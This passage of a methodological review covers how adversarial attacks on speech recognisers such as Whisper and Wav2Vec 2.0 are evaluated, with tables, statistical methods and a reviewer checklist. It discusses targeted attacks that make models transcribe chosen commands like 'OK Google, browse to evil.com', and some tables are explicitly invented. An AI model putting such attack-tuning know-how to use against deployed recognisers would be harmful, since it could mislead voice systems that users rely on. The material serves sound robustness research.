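Stronger attacks also change how the defence compares with standard adversarial training, which trains each model on attacks against itself. Across all languages and models, the average WER under attacks from the public model was 27.8% for *TransferBreaker* and 42.8% for standard adversarial training. When the attacker used the private model's own gradients, the two defences were within 0.6 points of each other in every column. *TransferBreaker* therefore has an advantage only against attackers without access to the private model,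 which is the threat it was designed for.

The last row of the table comes only from the 50-step attack. A 1,000-step run would be most useful for this row, because the attack uses the gradients of the model under test, so poor transfer couldn't be the reason if the extra steps didn't make the attack stronger.

### Comparing attacks at equal compute

MI-CWA, an ensemble attack, needs the most computation of the attacks in *TransferBreaker*. It searches for perturbations that work on six versions of the substitute model, saved at different points in its training. On the three Polish models, it raised the WER from 44.1% to 46.4%, from 40.7% to 42.8% and from 37.2% to 39.1%. These increases of about 2 points took roughly twelve times as much gradient computation as the 50-step attack on one substitute.

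With equal compute, the single-substitute attack could compute about 600 gradients per recording instead of 50. It could take 600 steps, or run twelve times from random starting points and keep the perturbation with the highest loss on the substitute. If either version also gained 2 points, the ensemble's advantage would come from extra computation, not its design.

The earlier table suggests that more steps alone would do little. PGD1000 takes twenty times as many steps as A-PGD, but the two attacks have almost the same average WER, at 24.1% and 24.0%. APGD+DI gained 2 points on average with 50 steps. Averaging twelve random transformations at each step might be a better use of 600 gradients, but Nafez and colleagues did not try this.

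The number of steps is a poor measure of compute. One step takes 16 gradients in the adapted attack on randomised smoothing and about 12 in the ensemble attack, while Square Attack needs no gradients but many transcriptions. Papers should report the number of forward and backward passes per recording.

Two attack algorithms should be compared at equal compute to decide which is better. But to measure how vulnerable a model is, each attack should run until it stops improving, because a real attacker doesn't have to stop at the compute limit set for the comparison. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

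### The verdict on a model depends on the attack

*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* tested seven recognisers against several attacks in 2022. Two use LSTMs, an older recurrent design, and two use Transformers, with one encoder-decoder and one CTC version of each. The other three are versions of Wav2Vec 2.0. The Transformers were harder to attack than the LSTMs with PGD, but easier to attack with Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack.

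The table shows results for the Carlini and Wagner attack and for a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm is untargeted and uses no gradients, and its average SNR was 20 dB.

| Model | Clean WER (%) | Carlini and Wagner, success (%) | Carlini and Wagner, SNR (dB) | Genetic, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.0 | 66 | 14 | 25.5 |
| LSTM CTC | 6.2 | 91 | 23 | 24.3 |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.1 | 100 | 37 | 21.6 |
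| Transformer CTC | 5.9 | 100 | 40 | 20.6 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, 100 hours | 6.3 | 100 | 35 | 13.2 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, 960 hours | 3.5 | 100 | 35 | 16.6 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 2.9 | 100 | 32 | 11.1 |

The LSTM encoder-decoder looks like the most robust model under the Carlini and Wagner attack and the least robust under the genetic one. Part of this reversal may be real, since a model can be easy to disrupt but hard to make output a chosen sentence. The LSTM encoder-decoder is clearly vulnerable to untargeted attacks, since PGD perturbations computed on the LSTM CTC model at 25 dB raised the encoder-decoder's WER to 121% in a transfer test.

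Its robustness to targeted attacks is less certain. The Carlini and Wagner attack begins with a large bound and shrinks it after each success, so it should eventually succeed on every recording if the initial bound is large enough and the attack runs for enough steps. A success rate of 66% suggests that the optimisation failed on the other third, or that the initial bound was too tight. According to the paper, the depth of the encoder-decoder models may hide their gradients.

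The genetic attack is even less reliable as a measure of vulnerability. It raised the WER of the 960-hour Wav2Vec 2.0 model from 3.5% to only 16.6%. Perturbations computed on the public pretrained version of that model, at the same 20 dB and without any transcripts, raised it to 96.4%. The paper has no noise baseline, but Gaussian noise at 20 dB added only about one point to the WER of WavLM, a similar model. The genetic attack therefore probably raised the WER by around 12 points more than noise would have, even though another attack could raise it 80 points further.

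## Reporting error rates at matched perceptibility

Once the attack, the controls and their levels are fixed, the reported margin depends on how the researchers score and average the transcripts. They should fix the scoring before running anything, transcribe the same recordings under every condition, calculate the margins, and then estimate how much of each margin could be due to chance.

### Fixing the scoring

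The first decision is which text counts as correct. Suppose the speaker says "book a table for two". The recogniser outputs "look a table for two" from the clean recording and "book a cable for two" under attack. Against the speaker's words, both transcripts have a WER of 20%, so the attack did not change the error rate. Against the clean transcript, the attacked one has a WER of 40%. The human reference is the right choice for a claim about errors, because scoring against the clean transcript measures how much the output changed, including changes that correct a mistake. Scoring against the clean transcript is useful when no human reference exists, but the noise baseline must then be scored the same way.

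The second decision is how to normalise the text before counting errors. Shah and colleagues remove punctuation and convert everything to lower case. This still counts "21" as an error if the reference has "twenty one", and "do not" as an error for "don't". Such differences may partly explain why Whisper small has a clean WER of 4.3% on LibriSpeech in their benchmark but 2.0% in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, although the second figure comes from only 75 recordings. Subtracting the clean WER from the attacked WER doesn't fully remove the problem, because under a strong attack most of these words are wrong anyway. The mismatch therefore raises the clean WER more than the attacked WER, which makes the attack look slightly weaker.

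The third is how to average. A pooled WER divides all the errors in the test set by all the reference words, while a per-recording WER averages the rates of individual recordings. If a two-word recording has three errors and a 28-word recording has seven, the pooled WER is 10/30, or 33%, but the per-recording WER is the average of 150% and 25%, or 88%. Shah and colleagues use the pooled WER, which they describe as common practice. The pooled WER is the better default because a few short recordings with many inserted words can't dominate it.

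Papers should also report substitutions, deletions and insertions separately, since a WER of 90% could come from deletions, which leave the transcript nearly empty, or from substitutions, which fill it with wrong words. The character error rate (CER) can also distinguish models with similar WERs. On Polish, the defended Whisper-medium and Wav2Vec 2.0 models of Nafez and colleagues have WERs of 24.2% and 24.8% under attack, but CERs of 9.7% and 6.9%. Wav2Vec 2.0 seems to make more small spelling errors, and Whisper to replace more words with quite different ones.

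The easiest way to allow for all of this is to save the numbers of substitutions, deletions, insertions and reference words for every recording under every condition. Anyone can then recalculate the results with a different average or a cap on insertions.

### Targeted attacks need more than one error rate

A single WER for a targeted attack measures either the damage to the true transcript or the attacker's progress towards the chosen sentence, but not both. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) report both measures in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition*. In their example, the speaker says "This is the human ASR output", the attacker wants "Transfer $1000 from my account", and the recogniser outputs "Transfer a sand from my account". The WER is 100% against the truth and 40% against the target. If the scorer spells out the sum as "one thousand dollars", the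 WER against the target becomes 43%.

The table shows some of their results for a 500-step PGD attack on the first 100 recordings of a LibriSpeech test set.

| WER (%) | Peak 0.01, truth | Peak 0.01, target | Peak 0.1, truth | Peak 0.1, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.8 | 40.7 | 100.6 | 16.5 |
| Slight random noise added | 101.4 | 16.4 | 101.2 | 17.2 |
| Noise plus a trained denoiser | 25.4 | 100.1 | 82.8 | 93.2 |

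At the smaller bound, the first two rows have similar WERs against the truth. The WER against the target is far lower when the defence added noise, which means the attacker came much closer to the chosen sentence. The noise shouldn't help the attacker, so this suggests that the attack on the undefended model had not converged. In the last row, at the larger bound, the denoiser keeps the attacker from getting the chosen sentence, but more than four words in five are still wrong. A paper that gave only the target WER could present this as a nearly complete defence.

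The success rate is the share of recordings whose transcript matches the target exactly, and neither WER measures it. A target WER of 16.5% could mean that about one recording in six failed completely or that almost every transcript had a small mistake. In the second case, the success rate would be near zero.

The target WER of the clean transcript is also needed as a starting point. It is close to 100% when the target is unrelated to what the speaker says, but only 20% when the speaker says "he is a good person" and the attacker wants "he is a bad person".

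### Every condition on the same recordings

The main results should cover clean speech, random noise, the stricter controls and the attacks, all on the same recordings. If running the full test set takes too much compute, a random sample is safer than the first 100 files. The LibriSpeech test set has 2,620 recordings from 40 speakers, about 65 each, so 100 consecutive files could come from only two or three people. Joshi and colleagues did compare their subset with the full set. The undefended model's WER on clean speech was 4.5% on the subset and 4.3% on the full set. Under a seven-step PGD attack with a peak bound of 0.001, its WER was 25.9% on the subset and 22.4% on the full set.

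Reporting error rates at several perturbation levels is better than reporting them at one. Nafez and colleagues ran their transferred attack at 17, 22, 27, 32 and 37 dB, which shows how quickly the damage falls as the perturbation gets quieter. Testing white noise at the same levels would have shown the attack's margin over noise at each one.

For each condition and level, a paper should report the perceptual score or listening result used for matching, along with the achieved SNR and its spread, because the matching may have failed on some recordings.

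### Excess error and equal-error gap

On a plot of WER against SNR, the excess error is the vertical distance between the attack and noise curves, and the equal-error gap is the horizontal distance between them.

The figures in this table are invented. They describe one recogniser with a clean WER of 4%.

| SNR (dB) | White noise, WER (%) | Attack, WER (%) | Excess error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
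| 40 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 30 | 5 | 50 | 45 |
| 20 | 8 | 92 | 84 |
| 10 | 20 | 104 | 84 |
| 0 | 50 | 110 | 60 |

At 30 dB, the excess error is 50 − 5 = 45 points. The attack reaches a WER of 50% at 30 dB and the noise reaches it at 0 dB, so the gap at that WER is 30 dB. The attack reaches a WER of 12% at 40 dB. The noise WER rises from 8% to 20% between 20 and 10 dB, so by linear interpolation it reaches 12% at about 16.7 dB, which gives a gap of about 23 dB.

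The excess error is misleading when either curve is close to its limit. In the table, it falls from 84 points at 10 dB to 60 at 0 dB because the noise has also begun to do a lot of damage. The attack itself does more damage at 0 dB. An author who reports only one level can also choose the one with the largest excess, here 10 or 20 dB. Inserted words can inflate the excess too.

The gap is unreliable where the noise curve is nearly flat. Between 30 and 20 dB, the noise WER changes by only 0.3 points per decibel, so a one-point error in the measured WER moves the estimated gap by more than 3 dB. Near a WER of 50%, the same error moves it by about 0.3 dB. Noise never reaches a WER of 92% within the tested range, so the results show only that the gap there is more than 20 dB. Such a value should be reported as a lower bound, not extrapolated. The gap also depends on the model's tolerance of noise,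 as the comparison of SpeechBrain and Whisper small showed.

To compare at matched perceptibility, the experimenter can plot both WERs against the perceptual score instead of the SNR. The vertical distance between the curves is then the excess error at equal audibility. This is a better summary than the horizontal distance, which is harder to interpret because it is in units of the perceptual score rather than decibels.

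### How much could be chance

A test set is a sample of possible recordings, and another sample would give a different WER. The bootstrap estimates this variation by resampling the recordings already tested. *SpliceOut* (2021), a paper on altering training audio to improve recognisers, records the correct words, substitutions, insertions and deletions in each sentence. It then draws 1,000 new test sets from these records with replacement and uses the spread of their WERs as the measure of uncertainty.

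Comparing an attack with noise calls for a paired bootstrap, which keeps each recording's results together. Let m be the number of reference words in a recording and e the number of errors under each condition. For each resampled set S, the excess error is

$$\text{excess}(S) = \frac{\sum_{i \in S}\left(e_i^{\text{attack}} - e_i^{\text{noise}}\right)}{\sum_{i \in S} m_i}$$

After 1,000 repetitions, the 25th and 975th values in ascending order are the ends of a 95% interval. Pairing usually narrows the interval because difficult recordings tend to have more errors under both conditions. Suppose the WERs of individual recordings have standard deviations of 30 points under attack and 15 under noise, with a correlation of 0.5. With 100 recordings of equal length, the standard error of the excess is 2.6 points with pairing and 3.4 points without it.

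*Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021) had to compare separate samples because its groups contained different speakers. It prefers intervals to significance tests alone because an interval also shows how large the uncertainty is. The same applies to attacks. With a few hundred recordings, almost any working attack will beat white noise by a statistically significant margin, so the size of the margin is more informative than the test result.

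Recordings by the same speaker are not independent, and treating them as if they were makes the interval too narrow. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) therefore resamples whole blocks, such as all the recordings of one speaker. A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If each speaker has k recordings and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

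$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

With 65 recordings per speaker, a within-speaker correlation of only 0.05 multiplies the variance by 4.2, which doubles the width of the interval. When researchers don't know which recordings belong together, they can estimate the blocks from the data, as *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) does. Resampling speakers works poorly when there are very few of them, so an interval from the TEDLIUM test set of recorded talks, which has only 16 speakers, is rough.

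The bootstrap doesn't cover randomness that all the recordings share. For ordinary noise, the formula can use each recording's average error count over several draws. For a universal perturbation, the result depends on one training run. Suppose five runs give WERs of 48%, 55%, 41%, 60% and 46%. The mean is 50%, with a 95% interval of about 9 points on either side. A bootstrap over thousands of recordings with one of these perturbations could give an interval of only 2 points on either side, centred anywhere from 41% to 60%.

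### The targeted attacks on Whisper

A success rate alone doesn't show how uncertain it is, and the uncertainty can be large when the sample is small. The targeted experiment in *There is more than one kind of robustness* used only 17 LibriSpeech recordings because attacking each one took about 25 minutes on Whisper medium. It used a modified version of Carlini and Wagner's attack to make each model output "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The modification gives extra weight to the first piece of text the model outputs because that piece was hard to change.

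Because the sample is so small, the usual interval of two standard errors either side doesn't work well. For 14 successes out of 17, or 82%, it would run from 64% to just over 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With p as the success rate, n as the number of recordings and z = 1.96, its limits are

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

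For 14 out of 17, this gives 59% to 94%. The table applies it to all nine Whisper models.

| Model | Successes out of 17 | 95% interval (%) | Mean SNR of successes (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en | 16 | 73–99 | 41.3 |
| base.en | 17 | 82–100 | 38.7 |
| small.en | 14 | 59–94 | 40.0 |
| medium.en | 13 | 53–90 | 40.5 |
| tiny | 14 | 59–94 | 36.6 |
| base | 13 | 53–90 | 35.1 |
| small | 9 | 31–74 | 32.0 |
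| medium | 11 | 41–83 | 29.5 |
| large | 14 | 59–94 | 26.6 |

The study concludes that multilingual models are harder to attack than English-only ones (marked ".en"), but no single pair of models proves this. The largest difference is between small.en, with 14 successful attacks, and small, with 9. If the two were equally vulnerable, a difference at least that large would still occur about one time in seven, assuming the two sets of recordings are independent. In all four pairs, though, fewer attacks succeed against the multilingual model, and those that do are louder. Together, these results make the conclusion plausible for this one target sentence.

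The SNR column has a separate problem because it averages over successes only. Suppose attack A succeeds on ten easy recordings at 40 dB and ten hard ones at 20 dB, for a mean of 30 dB. Attack B succeeds only on the easy ones, at 36 dB. B appears 6 dB quieter because its average leaves out the hard recordings, but it is 4 dB louder on every recording where both succeed. The same bias affects comparisons between models, so Whisper small's 32.0 dB from nine successes is not directly comparable with Whisper large's 26.6 dB from 14.

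Two of the averages also conflict with the study's rule that an attack counts as successful only if its SNR is above 30 dB. The averages for medium and large are 29.5 and 26.6 dB, which is impossible if every value averaged is above 30. The paper's results table describes successes as exact matches with the target and doesn't mention the SNR, so the reported rates probably ignore the 30 dB rule.

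Applying the rule could lower these rates considerably. The attack starts from a peak bound that the study equates with 15 dB on average. If none of the 14 successful perturbations on Whisper large was louder than that, at most ten could have been above 30 dB, since 11 would push the average past 26.6 dB. The success rate would then be at most 59% instead of 82%. The same calculation for medium gives at most ten successes instead of 11.

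A better way to report such an experiment is to give the share of all recordings on which the attack succeeded at 40 dB or quieter, 30 dB or quieter, and 20 dB or quieter. Failures stay in the denominator at every level, so an attack can't look quieter by failing more often.

### Speech Robust Bench and its unmatched levels

Speech Robust Bench, by Shah and colleagues, is a more ambitious attempt to evaluate noise and attacks together. It has 114 perturbations, including recorded noise, echo, changes of speed and pitch, and filters. It also includes accented speech, meetings, dinner parties, synthetic voices, PGD and a universal attack. Its basic measure is WER degradation, the WER under a condition minus the WER on clean speech. For added noise and attacks, both WERs come from the same recordings. For meetings and accents, the clean WER comes from audiobooks, so the degradation also reflects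 differences in vocabulary and speakers.

To average over such different conditions, the benchmark divides each rise in error rate by the estimated loss of speech quality. This gives more weight to errors on recordings that still sound good. For example, the accented recordings are clean, so their estimated quality loss is small, and the division turns a 205-point rise for Nvidia's Canary on accented Spanish into 700.

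The division has a weakness, because the quality scores' mean of 50 is arbitrary. White noise scores 52.4 on average at 30 dB and 100.9 at 0 dB, so an error at 30 dB counts 1.9 times as much as one at 0 dB. If the scores had a mean of 100 and the same spread, the ratio would be only 1.5. The adjusted figures can rank models under one fixed set of conditions, but their absolute size means little.

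Shah and colleagues don't apply this division to the attacks because each model gets its own perturbation, so the quality loss, and therefore the divisor, would differ between models. This is a good reason, since a model could otherwise look more robust just because the attack on it sounded worse. But without the division, the results don't account for audibility. Reporting the quality scores of each model's attacked recordings, or matching the attacks on those scores, would solve both problems.

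The levels don't match either. According to the benchmark's table of settings, the noise runs from 30 to 0 dB and the attacks from 40 to 10 dB, so the average noise is 10 dB louder than the average attack. In the invented table above, the average WER over these ranges is 21% for noise and 65% for the attack, a difference of 44 points. Over the three levels they share, the averages are 11% and 82%, a difference of 71 points. Excess error therefore can't be calculated from the benchmark's averages, but anyone with its per-level results could calculate it at 30, 20 and 10 dB.

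The benchmark also defines SNR differently when training and testing the universal attack. During training, it converts the SNR into a limit on the perturbation's peak relative to the speech's peak. During testing, it scales the perturbation to an SNR based on energy. For speech with a peak of 0.5 and an RMS value of 0.06, a saturated perturbation trained at a nominal 40 dB has an energy-based SNR of about 22 dB, so testing at 40 dB would reduce its level by 18 dB. Training at that quieter level would probably have produced a more effective perturbation, which may be one reason why the universal attacks did so little damage.

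Whisper large-v2 ranked first for English on ordinary distortions, and Canary, which led a public leaderboard of speech recognisers at the time, ranked fifth. Larger models tended to be more robust, while the amount of training data made little difference. The benchmark ranks Wav2Vec 2.0 models as the most robust under PGD, but this ranking depends heavily on the test set.

| Rise in WER under PGD (points) | LibriSpeech | TEDLIUM | Reported average |
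|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.6 | 63.6 | 53.6 |
| Whisper medium | 51.9 | 61.3 | 56.6 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 44.3 | 17.9 | 31.1 |
| HuBERT XL | 54.4 | 19.1 | 36.8 |
| Canary 1B | 61.7 | – | 61.7 |

On LibriSpeech, Whisper large-v2 does slightly better than Wav2Vec 2.0 large. The advantage of Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT comes entirely from TEDLIUM, which Canary's average doesn't include. The TEDLIUM figures are also surprising, because HuBERT XL has a clean WER of 2.1% on LibriSpeech and 14.7% on TEDLIUM, and it would be strange if it resisted attacks much better on TEDLIUM. The attack may have failed to converge on that dataset.

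This also weakens the evidence that models robust to noise are more vulnerable to attack. Seven English models in the main results have separate LibriSpeech figures. For these models, the rank correlation between robustness to noise and robustness to attack is −0.7 on the averaged results but only −0.2 on LibriSpeech alone.

Shah and colleagues also compare WER for women and men using the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so a value of 1 means women's WER is twice men's. On LibriSpeech, attacks raised Whisper large-v2's WER more for women than for men. The test set has only 20 speakers of each sex, so this comparison needs a confidence interval computed by resampling speakers.

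### Armory's table without a noise row

Armory, a software platform for testing attacks and defences, reports results for attacks at fixed SNRs on its *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* page. The rows below are for an undefended Deep Speech 2 model with a clean WER of 10% to 11%. The Kenansville attack removes the weaker parts of the speech spectrum and doesn't use gradients.

| WER against the truth (%) | 20 dB | 30 dB | 40 dB | Recordings |
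|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenansville | 27 | 11 | 10 | 1,000 |
| PGD, untargeted | 46 | 46 | 33 | 100 |
| PGD, random target sentence | 103 | 102 | 88 | 100 |

Because the table lists SNRs, adding a row of WERs for white noise would show how much error each attack causes beyond that of noise at the same SNR. Without that row, readers can only estimate this excess. In Żelasko and colleagues' experiments, Gaussian noise gave DeepSpeech 2 a WER of 20.9% at an SNR of about 16 dB, assuming speech of ordinary loudness. If Armory's model is similar, noise at 20 dB should cause a WER below 21%, so the untargeted attack's excess error at that level would be at least 25 points.

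The untargeted attack looks weak in any case. It causes no higher WER at 20 dB than at 30 dB, despite the larger budget, and the targeted attack does more than twice as much damage to the true transcript at every level.

Armory's table also mixes two kinds of WER in one column. A third attack, labelled "Imperceptible ASR", has a WER of 63% after 100 steps and 11% after 400. These figures appear to be measured against the target, so 11% means the attack almost always produced its target sentence, whereas 11% for Kenansville at 30 dB means the attack had almost no effect.

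A second set of results uses targets that contradict the speaker, such as "bad" in place of "good", and reports how many transcripts agree with the true sentence, contradict it or do neither. Under PGD, 98% of transcripts contradicted the true sentence at 20 dB, 95% at 30 dB and 53% at 40 dB. WER against the true sentence would make these attacks look mild, because changing one word in five is enough to contradict it. The contradiction rate also needs baselines, because 5% of transcripts counted as contradictions even without an attack, and noise might raise that figure by garbling important words.

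### A model results table

The figures below are invented. They describe 200 recordings from 40 speakers, with each perturbation scaled so that listeners pick the clean recording out of a pair about 76% of the time. The phase-scrambled control has the same energy as the attack, so its audibility only approximately matches the attack's. Each noise row averages ten draws per recording, and the intervals come from a paired bootstrap over speakers.

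| Condition | Mean SNR (SD), dB | PESQ | Listeners correct (%) | Sub. / del. / ins. (%) | WER (%) | Attack minus this row (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | – | – | 2.9 / 0.5 / 0.6 | 4.0 | 59.5 (55–64) |
| White noise | 34 (1) | 3.5 | 76 | 3.2 / 0.6 / 0.6 | 4.4 | 59.1 (55–63) |
| Noise shaped by masking threshold | 22 (3) | 3.5 | 75 | 6.0 / 1.8 / 0.7 | 8.5 | 55.0 (51–59) |
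| Phase-scrambled attack | 25 (2) | 3.4 | 78 | 5.2 / 1.3 / 0.7 | 7.2 | 56.3 (52–60) |
| Attack | 25 (2) | 3.5 | 76 | 48.0 / 9.5 / 6.0 | 63.5 | – |

The last column gives the attack's rise in error over clean speech in the first row and its excess error over each control in the other rows. Here, the excess over shaped noise is the best single figure to quote, because that control is as hard to hear as the attack and raises the error rate the most of the three. A full paper would repeat the table at two or more other levels and add the equal-error gap where the curves allow it. For a targeted attack, it would also report the success rate and the WER against the target.

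### Checklist for reviewers

- Does every WER come with its reference text, normalisation rules and averaging method?
- Did clean speech, noise, controls and attacks use the same recordings?
- Does random noise appear at each of the attack's levels, on each model tested, including transfer targets and defended models?
- Does the paper report the SNR and perceptual score that each condition actually achieved, with their spread?
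- If it claims that the attack is hard to hear, did listeners judge the attack and the noise in the same session?
- Does at least one control share the attack's spectrum and loudness over time?
- Did the attack get stronger with more steps and a larger budget?
- For targeted attacks, does the paper give the success rate over all recordings and the WER against both texts?
- Do the intervals allow for repeated speakers, noise draws and, for universal perturbations, training runs?
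- If any WER is above 100%, how much of it comes from insertions?
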